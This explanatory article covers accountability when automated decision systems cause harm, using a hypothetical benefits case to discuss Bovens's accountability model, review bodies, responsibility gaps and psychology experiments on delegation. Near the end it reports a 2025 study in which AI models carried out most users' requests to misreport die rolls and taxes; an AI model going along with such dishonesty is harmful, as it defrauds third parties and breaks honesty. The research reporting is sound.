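# Accountability and self-review when automated decision systems cause harm

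## What an automated decision is and who can review one that did harm

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, a decision or action affecting people. The simplest are fixed formulas that a clerk could work through by hand, such as a rule that raises a debt whenever two income records disagree. The most complex are AI agents, AI models that carry out a task by taking many actions with software tools. Public agencies use automated decision systems to pay benefits and look for fraud, carmakers use them to steer and brake, and companies use them to write and run code. When such a system harms someone, the job of finding out what happened and who is responsible can fall to the engineers who built the software, an ombudsman, a court or a public inquiry. These reviewers differ in the questions they ask, the evidence they can demand and how much they depend on the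 organisation under review.

Suppose that Joan Pryce receives a housing benefit. The agency that pays her runs a program that checks claimants against the tax office's payroll records and treats two records as one person when surname, first initial and date of birth match. Janet Pryce, who has the same date of birth, starts a well-paid job in another city. The program adds Janet's wages to Joan's claim, which puts Joan over the income limit, and recommends stopping her payments. A case officer with sixty recommendations to review that morning confirms it. Joan misses her rent and spends weeks trying to prove that the job isn't hers.

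The developer is the organisation that builds the system, here the company that wrote the program. Its engineers used a loose matching rule because the agency's specification required one, and they assumed that agency staff would catch the bad matches. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and in whose name the system acts. Its managers relied on the developer's test results and on a legal adviser who told them the matching was legal. The case officer is the operator, the person who runs, supervises or signs off the system's decisions day to day. She accepted the match because her screen showed it as a fact, although she could have seen both first names with one click. Accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong is called automation bias. Even Joan deferred for a while, because she thought the agency must know something she had forgotten.

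A deferred-to authority is a person, organization or machine whose conclusions others accept without checking. This small case has at least four: the developer, the legal adviser, the program and the agency.

### Accountability as a duty to a forum

Much recent writing on accountability for algorithms takes its central definition from a study of the European Union, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens described accountability as a relation between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, the specific person or body that receives the actor's account. The definition has seven conditions: (1) the actor is in a relationship with a forum; the actor has (2) an obligation (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct; the forum can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement; and (7) the actor may face consequences.

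Each condition rules something out. The benefits agency could publish its matching rule and still be accountable to nobody, because publication does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise the rule. Consulting claimants' groups before the launch would not count either, because accountability in this sense concerns what an actor has already done. The helpline worker who explains the decision to Joan does not make the agency accountable, because she can ask him questions but her opinion of his answers has no consequences.

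Scholars disagree about the seventh condition, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of a sanction, because this distinguishes being answerable from giving out information at will. He prefers the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but often win redress for complainants. The consequences may also be indirect, as when an ombudsman criticises an agency, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency's head.

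A two-party model of actors and forums gives the injured person no fixed place. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, with courts often arbitrating when the parties contest a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) makes a stronger claim about what victims are owed, arguing that suffering a blameworthy harm is almost always enough to make someone a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. In practice, Joan would be a party before a tribunal. A British public inquiry could hear her as a witness or make her a core participant, a formal role for people with a significant interest in the matter. She would probably be absent from the agency's own review.

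The forum also has to decide whom to question. So many officials handle a policy, and staff move on so often, that outsiders struggle to learn who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways round it: a forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, have its head answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He considers the last morally the most adequate, though it depends on the knowledge that outsiders lack. All four were designed for a single organisation. Joan's loss involves a software company, a benefits agency and a tax office, and each could answer truthfully for its own part and then refer the forum to the next.

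### Cause, blame and liability

Holding an actor to account involves several tasks that people often treat as one. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, distinguishes three: establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility, judging conduct against a standard, and being able to sanction it.

A harm usually has several causes. The loose rule, the shared birthday, the missing check and the officer's click all contributed to Joan's loss, and a change in any one of them would have kept her payments going. Blame is a judgement that a person deserves reproach, and it normally depends on what that person knew and could have done. The officer caused the loss as directly as anyone, but she may deserve little reproach because she had sixty cases to clear and a misleading screen. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems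 due but no person meets the usual conditions for it. Courts decide legal liability, which attaches a penalty or a duty to compensate to certain conduct, sometimes without any fault. Accountability comes before all of these. The agency owes an explanation even if it did nothing wrong, and the forum may approve of the agency's conduct after reviewing it.

Under Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005*, a public inquiry panel cannot determine anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it must not hold back merely because readers may infer liability from the facts it finds. According to the official notes to the Act, the public often wants an inquiry to say who is to blame, but inquiries exist to restore confidence by finding facts and preventing a recurrence. The barrister Jason Beer nonetheless lists "who is to blame" among the questions that inquiries address, according to *Public inquiries*, a guide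 from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Both views can be right, because an inquiry may severely criticise a named official and leave a court to decide whether that official broke the law.

### Four possible reviewers

The cheapest way to review a decision is self-review, in which the system that made the decision assesses what it did. Self-review tells us almost nothing when the system is a fixed formula. If the matching program runs again on the same records, it will match the two Pryces again.

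An AI agent does leave something to assess, its transcript, which is the stored record of its inputs, reasoning and actions. Most transcripts include a chain of thought, the reasoning that an AI model writes out before it answers or acts. If an agent had handled Joan's file, the transcript would show that it opened the payroll record, what it wrote about whether J. Pryce was one person or two, and the command that stopped the money. The chain of thought is useful evidence, but it can leave out factors that shaped the action. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that on Bovens's model any kind of record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. A transcript can do this only if the forum can obtain it.

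With a transcript, the agency could ask the agent, in the same session, whether it had acted properly. It could also ask a fresh copy of the same model, with no memory of the episode, to judge the transcript. The fresh copy would judge the action as if another agent had taken it. But because it had the same training, it is also likely to miss mistakes that come from that training.

An internal review by the organisation that built or used the system can uncover facts that aren't in any transcript, such as who asked for the loose rule and why. Software companies commonly use a blameless review, which looks for causes and fixes without assigning fault to individuals. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the company's version. Teams agree in advance which events require a review, such as data loss or an outage beyond a set length. They then write a report on the incident, its impact, the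 repair, the root causes and the follow-up work, assuming that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Senior engineers check the draft, including whether the root cause goes deep enough. Teams withhold blame because people who fear punishment hide problems. Google credits the practice with fewer outages but gives no figures.

A blameless review hardly counts as accountability under Bovens's definition, because by design no individual faces consequences for what it finds. Bovens distinguishes three reasons for wanting accountability: democratic control, preventing the abuse of power, and learning. He warns that an arrangement can serve one well and another badly. Blameless review serves learning, but because it assumes good faith, it is poorly suited to cases where somebody knew the rule was wrong and kept quiet.

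External review means review by a body outside the organisation, whether or not that body can compel evidence. It includes both a university team that tests the matching rule at the agency's invitation and a court that can order the agency to open its files.

### The parts of independence

An outside reviewer's independence depends on who appoints and pays it, who sets its scope, who controls the evidence, and who can edit or withhold its report. INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, set out eight principles of independence for such offices in its *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), including security of tenure, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide what to publish and when, and adequate money and staff. INTOSAI also acknowledges in the declaration that no audit office meets all of its detailed provisions.

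A British public inquiry has strong powers to obtain evidence but weaker legal guarantees of independence. The minister, whose own department may be under examination, appoints every member of the panel, pays the expenses, sets the terms of reference and can amend them. The *Inquiries Act 2005* forbids the minister to appoint anyone whose interests or associations could reasonably cast doubt on the panel's impartiality. The chair can require people to testify and produce documents, and refusing without reasonable excuse is an offence that can carry a prison sentence. The minister normally publishes the report and must publish it in full, except for material that the law or the public interest requires the minister to withhold. The minister can also end the inquiry early, or remove its chair on specified grounds. The Institute for Government notes that no minister has ever done either, so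 inquiries have been more independent in practice than the Act guarantees.

The scope of a review can determine its result before anyone looks at the evidence. If the agency asks a reviewer only whether the officer followed procedure in Joan's case, the reviewer will answer yes and never examine the matching rule.

Access to evidence matters especially with software, because the developer and the deployer hold the code, logs and test results. Some British inquiries are non-statutory and cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. The inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon accounting software began without that power, and the government later made it statutory. Organisations under scrutiny have also lied. After 97 football fans died in a crush at Hillsborough stadium in 1989, the police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the crowd. An independent inquiry found this only in 2012. The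 families' campaign led to a bill that would oblige public officials to tell the truth about such events (Lawless, 2026, *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The bill passed the Commons in July 2026 and went to the House of Lords. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, the duty would also cover some private contractors, and the bill's explanatory notes give the example of a company that supplies defective software to a public authority. The Institute for Government describes a narrower duty that covers only public bodies and officials. The scope of the duty would determine whether the developer in Joan's case had to be candid as well as the agency.

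### The main forms of review

Powers vary from country to country, and the table gives the usual position.

| Form of review | Question it answers | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blameless review | What allowed this to happen, and what would stop a repeat? | Uses the organisation's own records and the cooperation of its staff; proposes fixes; disciplines nobody |
| Internal audit | Did the organisation follow its own rules, and do its controls work? | Sees internal records; reports to managers or the board, who decide what to do |
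| Ombudsman | Did a public body treat this person properly? | Investigates, criticises and suggests a remedy; usually cannot enforce it |
| Tribunal | Was this decision correct under the rules? | Can usually set the decision aside or replace it |
| Accident investigation | What caused the accident, and how can others avoid one like it? | Examines wreckage, recordings and data; makes safety recommendations; typically does not assign blame or liability |
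| Public inquiry | What happened, why, and what should change? | With a statutory basis, compels testimony and documents; cannot rule on liability or enforce its recommendations |
| Anti-corruption body | Did an official act dishonestly or abuse a position? | Often compels evidence; may publish findings or refer a case to prosecutors |
| Court | Did someone break the law or owe a remedy? | Makes binding orders, awards damages and, in criminal cases, punishes |

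No single type of review in the table would do everything Joan Pryce might want. A tribunal could restore her payments by ruling on her claim, but the matching rule might still be applied to everyone else's. A blameless review might fix the rule but pay her nothing. An ombudsman could examine how the agency treated her during those weeks on the helpline, which a tribunal may consider irrelevant.

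A public inquiry could examine the whole scheme, but completed British inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average, and statutory ones took about twice as long as the rest. The Institute for Government counts 54 British inquiries that made 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, and puts the cost of completed inquiries over those years at £1.5 billion or more in 2024 prices. The Institute's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) adds that the decision to hold an inquiry is political, that inquiries often begin without a shared understanding of their purpose, and that low public trust leads people to regard statutory inquiries as the gold standard. A police investigation into the same events commonly delays an inquiry, because witnesses who might face charges risk incriminating themselves if they testify.

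## Arguments about whether anyone is responsible when many people and a machine contribute

A court or an inquiry can hold someone to account only if it can find someone who ought to answer for the harm. Philosophers and political theorists have given several reasons why it might not find such a person when many people contribute to the harm or a machine makes part of the decision. Some of their arguments show only that the responsible people are hard to identify, while others are meant to show that no one is responsible.

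### Many hands

The problem of many hands got its name from Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to say that any one of them meets these conditions.

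Thompson doesn't conclude that nobody is responsible. Like Bovens, he would rather judge individuals separately than blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. As he explains in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, and the search for others who were responsible often ends there. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each did.

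Thompson thinks that many of the excuses individuals give for their part in a harm are weaker than they look. Someone who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling an oil well is responsible for that failure, even if nobody caused all the environmental damage from the spill. Ignorance is a poor excuse for missing a common kind of mistake, because a competent official should plan for those. The managers at Joan Pryce's benefits agency could have known that a rule comparing only first initials would sometimes treat two strangers as the same person, even though they could not have known that the program would confuse her with Janet.

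Thompson accepts that this method has a limit, because the harm from a large disaster may exceed what all the individuals involved can fairly answer for together. He therefore wants investigators to separate personal mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure. He also wants named people to take charge of monitoring that structure, so that everyone knows whom to ask if it fails again.

Thompson cites the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, as an investigation that got this wrong. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It reported that information "was not shared", so readers could not tell who had failed to share it or whose job needed to change. Thompson wants individuals named mainly so that their jobs can be redesigned, and only secondarily so that anyone can be punished. A blameless review could satisfy him if it recorded who decided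 what.

### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make these problems worse. She took blame to require that a person caused a harm through some faulty action, and she described four barriers that keep blameworthy people from having to answer:

- **Many hands.** Teams of programmers, outside suppliers and hardware makers all contribute to a system, which hides who caused the harm.
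- **"Bugs".** Programmers describe errors as an unavoidable hazard of software, which hides the fact that somebody was at fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine and stop looking for a person.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim strong property rights in their software while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what it does.

She concluded that nobody would answer for a growing number of harms. The barriers come from how companies make and sell software and how people think about it, so in principle people can lower them.

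In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Nissenbaum and three colleagues return to the barriers and argue that machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more plausible, because everyone expects a statistical model to make some errors. They imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If a patient complains about a missed tumour, the developer can reply that the system is performing as promised. If she says that this doesn't explain what happened to her, the developer can call her case a bug. Neither reply addresses people's decision to release a system with that error rate.

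Machine learning has also increased the number of people who contribute to a system. A small company may build its product on a model that a large company trained, which itself contains the work of many people. The small company may not know which uses the model's makers considered appropriate, and the makers may never have specified any.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. He began with the ordinary rule that people are responsible for what they control. An operator who uses a machine as its manufacturer specified accepts responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

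His argument then has four steps:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules on which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Nobody can therefore be justly responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.
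4. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could perhaps prove that the lift's waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

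The first step is the weakest. The manufacturer can't predict which passenger the lift will strand, but it knows that a machine that learns by trial and error will strand somebody. Matthias replies that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate question.

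Some people think that responsibility falls on whoever chooses to deploy a machine. The managers at a benefits agency fully control whether to run a program that they know will sometimes be wrong, how quickly it can stop a payment and how easily a claimant can object. If they choose badly, they are at fault for exposing claimants to the risk, even if they could not have foreseen what would happen to Joan. If they took every reasonable precaution, they may not deserve reproach, but they may still owe her an explanation and compensation, which strict liability can require without proof of fault. This view leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than Matthias's, limited to harms that occur despite reasonable care.

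### Is there one gap or several?

Joan's program is a fixed formula that never learns, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before learning machines existed. They divide the problem into four kinds of gap.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
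| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | A person who can fairly take the blame | A road crash that none of the people behind an automated driving system could individually predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its decisions to a forum | A government that relies on a private company's system |
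| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm beforehand | Engineers or managers who consider only the technical benefits of a product |

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. A court could order the developer to compensate Joan without anyone telling her why the program chose her. The gap in public accountability is the most relevant to welfare agencies. When an agency automates its decisions, much of the case officers' discretion passes to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. Claimants never meet these people, who often work for private contractors.

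Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology and even extend in some ways to machines. The objection to including machines is that they can't answer in the way a forum needs. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions.

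Maximilian Kiener reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025). He argues that many people are usually responsible for a harm that AI causes, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. This fits Joan's case well, because the developer, the managers, the legal adviser and the case officer each did something open to criticism. A forum would mainly struggle to decide how much to ask of each.

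Others accept that gaps exist but consider some of them acceptable. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this, and Simpson and Müller think it should tolerate similar failures of AI, provided the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each individual as low as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they doubt that we can use the comparison to identify which ones, because it depends on knowing what reasonable care is, which is disputed for AI.

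John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Some decisions wrong somebody whichever way they go, such as which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, and the person who decides carries a moral burden afterwards. Danaher argues that handing such a choice to a machine can be worthwhile because nobody has to carry that burden. His argument does little to excuse a benefits agency, because whether J. Pryce is one person or two has a correct answer that an official could have found.

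*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges people who worry about these gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why anyone should be concerned if it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer some reasons for concern. Victims may be less likely to receive compensation, people may lose the ability to make sense of their anger, and designers and operators who can legitimately escape blame will have less incentive to be careful.

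### When three checks fail

Part of the many-hands problem comes from how we test for causes. Suppose that after Joan's case the agency adds three checks. The program now compares full first names, a case officer reads both records, and a supervisor reviews the file. The agency stops a person's payments only if at least two of the three accept the match. All three then accept a false match, and Alan Reed loses his benefit.

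Lawyers commonly apply the but-for test, which asks whether a harm would have happened without a particular act. If the program had caught the error, the officer and the supervisor would still have outvoted it, and Alan would have lost his money anyway. The same is true if only the officer or only the supervisor had caught it. Under the but-for test, then, none of the three failures caused the loss.

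If the supervisor had done her job, the program and the officer would still have outvoted her, but each of their failures would have passed the but-for test, because correcting either one would have saved Alan's payments. Because she failed too, neither of their failures passes. The test therefore has the strange implication that an agency could apparently remove everyone's responsibility by employing one more careless person.

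Legal theorists have proposed a better test for such cases, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A failure is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that failure. Call the failures of the program, the officer and the supervisor P, O and S. P and O together are enough to stop the payments, but neither is enough alone, so both are causes. S is also a cause, because O and S together are enough and O alone is not.

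The NESS test doesn't count everyone involved as a cause. If a clerk misspelled Alan's street on the letter notifying him, the misspelling would not be a necessary part of any set of conditions sufficient to stop his payments. The test also doesn't determine how blameworthy a cause is. P is a software failure, and before blaming anyone for it we would have to find out who wrote, tested and approved the name check.

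Elections raise the same question. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that every vote for a winning party helps to cause its victory, even when the party wins by far more votes than it needs, and that each of these voters shares moral responsibility for the result. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions (2015)*, a philosophy blog post, grants that such votes are causal contributions but expresses doubt that this kind of causation matters morally. That doubt has less force in the agency's case, because the officer had a duty to read the records even though two other people neglected their own duties.

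### When nobody is responsible

A responsibility void is an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which none of them is responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees criticise earlier writers as "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in group decisions. They use the NESS test to identify contributors, and hold a contributor responsible only if he had another option that was less likely to make him a cause of the harm.

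This condition allows for a responsibility void. Suppose the developer had no way to discover that the tax office's file sometimes shortens first names, and the officer's screen showed her only the initial. The supervisor had four hundred files to open, and her software approved any that she had not opened within an hour. Each failure is still a cause of Alan's loss under the NESS test, but none of the three people is responsible, because none had a realistic way to avoid contributing.

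There is no void once we include the manager who approved the one-hour limit, since she could have chosen differently. Many apparent voids may arise because the forum has looked only at the people closest to the decision. Braham and van Hees themselves concluded in their 2011 paper on responsibility voids that the conditions for a void are so restrictive that voids matter less than people suppose.

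Braham and van Hees later proved, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2017), that for a large class of situations, any procedure that no single person controls can rule out voids, where no one is responsible for an outcome, only if it allows fragmentation. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, as when the developer answers for the false match and the manager for the missing safeguard, but neither answers for everything that happened to Alan. In these situations, an agency that wants to guarantee that someone is always responsible must either let one person settle the outcome or accept that responsibility may be fragmented.

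### Blame on the nearest person

A person can also receive too much blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which someone with little control over an automated system takes most of the blame for its failure. The title compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

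One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks before the accident that a pipe kept clogging, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

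In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them.

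Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that people judged their actions apart from the design, maintenance and management that shaped them. Rules can distort judgment in the same way. Under American certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed.

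People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see some of the trouble but was poorly placed to correct it. Her argument rests on a few accidents that were already well known, so we can't infer from it how common the pattern is. Elish also applies the argument to the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in 2018.

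An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, extends her idea to the time before an accident. Operators constantly correct a system's mistakes, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. If Joan's case officer had caught nine bad matches that morning and missed the tenth, the agency's figures would have shown an accurate program and one human error.

Diffusion of responsibility leaves people with less responsibility than their conduct deserves, while a crumple zone leaves one person with more. The same case can involve both. If the agency disciplined Joan's case officer and closed the file, it would hold the officer responsible for too much and ignore the responsibility of the managers who set the officer's workload.

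The difference matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse. A forum that insists on naming an individual is less likely to leave no one responsible, but the easiest person to name is usually the operator, whose click is in the records. Refusing to name anyone would protect both the officer and her managers. To avoid both mistakes, the forum has to work out what each person knew and could have changed, including people who never handled Joan's file.

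How often either failure occurs depends on how people and institutions behave, so it can't be settled by argument alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's warning that people who can escape blame will take less care is a prediction about psychology, and so is the claim that a third check makes the other two less thorough. Under the NESS test, the officer's failure is a cause of Alan's loss either way, but it would take an experiment to find out whether she would have read the records more closely if she had been the only person checking.

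## Experiments on shared responsibility, orders and delegation to machines

Psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether people take less care when others could act instead. In experiments, researchers randomly assign people to act alone or with others. Because the two groups are much alike at the start, any difference in their behavior probably comes from whether they acted alone. Inquiries and appeal records rarely allow such a comparison.

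### Bystanders and orders

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each participant to feel or bear less responsibility as the number of participants grows. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested it in 1968. Students in New York sat alone in small rooms and listened over an intercom to recordings that they took for other students talking with them. One of these supposed students then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The students couldn't see or hear how anyone else reacted, so they could not have been copying other people's calm.

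In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined decades of such studies and confirmed the effect, although it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. The victim isn't always worse off when each person is less likely to help. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues reported on security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. Somebody intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. An agency that adds checkers may therefore gain something, but less than in proportion to their number.

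In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment on obedience to authority, an experimenter told 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake. The shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the participants continued to the highest setting, 450 volts. Jerry Burger repeated the procedure in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of his participants were ready to go on. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed what Milgram's participants had said afterwards about whether they believed the shocks were real. Those who did were more likely to have disobeyed, so some of the obedience may have come from people who suspected that nobody was being hurt.

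Milgram's experiment couldn't show whether orders make people feel less responsible. In 2016, Emilie Caspar and colleagues looked for an indirect sign. Participants pressed a key that gave a partner a painful shock or cost the partner money, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. A tone followed each press, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they chose the action, so many psychologists use these estimates to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what one does and causes. Participants gave longer estimates under orders. The measure is disputed, because Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found in 2019 that delays also seem shorter when people take no intentional action. Even if orders weaken the feeling of control, a forum may still hold the person responsible.

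### Delegating a dishonest task

People who delegate a task to a machine can profit from dishonesty without carrying it out themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this dishonesty depends on how people instruct the machine. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program report them.

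| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting in person | Entered each result | 95% |
| Written rules | Told the program what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

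These figures come from an experiment with 597 Americans who had no choice about the method. In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose to report in person instead. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the table.

Köbis and colleagues think that dishonesty is easier when people don't have to spell it out. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone leave the details to the program, whereas writing a rule to report every 1 as a 6 makes them face the fact that it is a lie. The results only partly support this explanation, because honesty also fell when people had to write the false rules explicitly, which the researchers had not expected. Participants were also asked about their moral emotions, but their answers followed no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people requested more cheating, but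 not that they felt less guilty about it.

The scoring makes the dial look somewhat worse than it is. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have been scored as honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported totals instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

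The dial resembles the targets that managers give to developers. If the managers at Joan Pryce's benefits agency asked for a program that maximises savings, they would never have to tell anyone to stop paying people who qualify.

Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human delegates by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both. By their own description, the writers asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. In a similar experiment, participants earned income and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 83% of the income and human delegates to declare 85%. When instructions were equally easy to write for machines and people, participants asked for similar levels of honesty from both.

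Human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for complete dishonesty, even though refusing cost them money, while AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. The most effective way to reduce the models' dishonesty was to end the user's instructions with an explicit ban on the particular lie. A general reminder about honesty had much less effect on most models. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The findings about the people giving instructions don't depend on the model in the same way.

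Delegation can also improve behaviour. In a 2022 experiment reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, members of a group risked losing their money unless they contributed enough to a common fund. Groups cooperated more when artificial agents played on their behalf. One likely reason is that participants had to commit in advance and could not withhold contributions later because others had done so. Commitment had no such benefit in the die task, because participants had nothing to gain from cooperating.

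### Sharing the decision with a machine

Joan's case officer shared her decision with a program rather than delegating it. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, studied shared decisions in an experiment with 399 people in Jena, most of them students. A decider chose between a fair split, which gave everyone €10, and a selfish one, which gave the decider €12 and another person €2. About 61 deciders chose alone, about 61 with another person, and about 61 with a computer that followed the choices of earlier human deciders. When two shared the decision, the selfish split took effect only if both chose it.

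The deciders then rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The averages imply a drop of about 16 points for those who shared it with a computer, so the ratings were about the same with either partner. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer than with another person, because a computer can't take blame as a person can.

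It was partly reasonable for the deciders to feel less responsible, because choosing the selfish split did not guarantee that outcome. But each of them could still have prevented it, whatever the partner did.

The deciders' behaviour changed less than their ratings. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner and least common among people who decided alone, but neither these differences nor those in guilt were statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues had found a large effect, with 65% of people choosing selfishly in pairs and 26% alone, but it was much smaller, and such small studies often exaggerate effects.

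Published summaries of the Jena study also differ. The abstract of a conference version by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reports a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the abstract of the journal article by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) reports none. The 2018 figures could support either statement, depending on the comparison. People who shared the decision felt less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone, whatever type of partner they had. But people with a computer partner felt about 19 points more responsible for the money that the other member of their team received.

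### Who gets blamed

People may also delegate to avoid punishment by others. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people in Germany solve visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether another person's payment would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another person for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm was programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could raise or lower the participant's earnings by up to €4.

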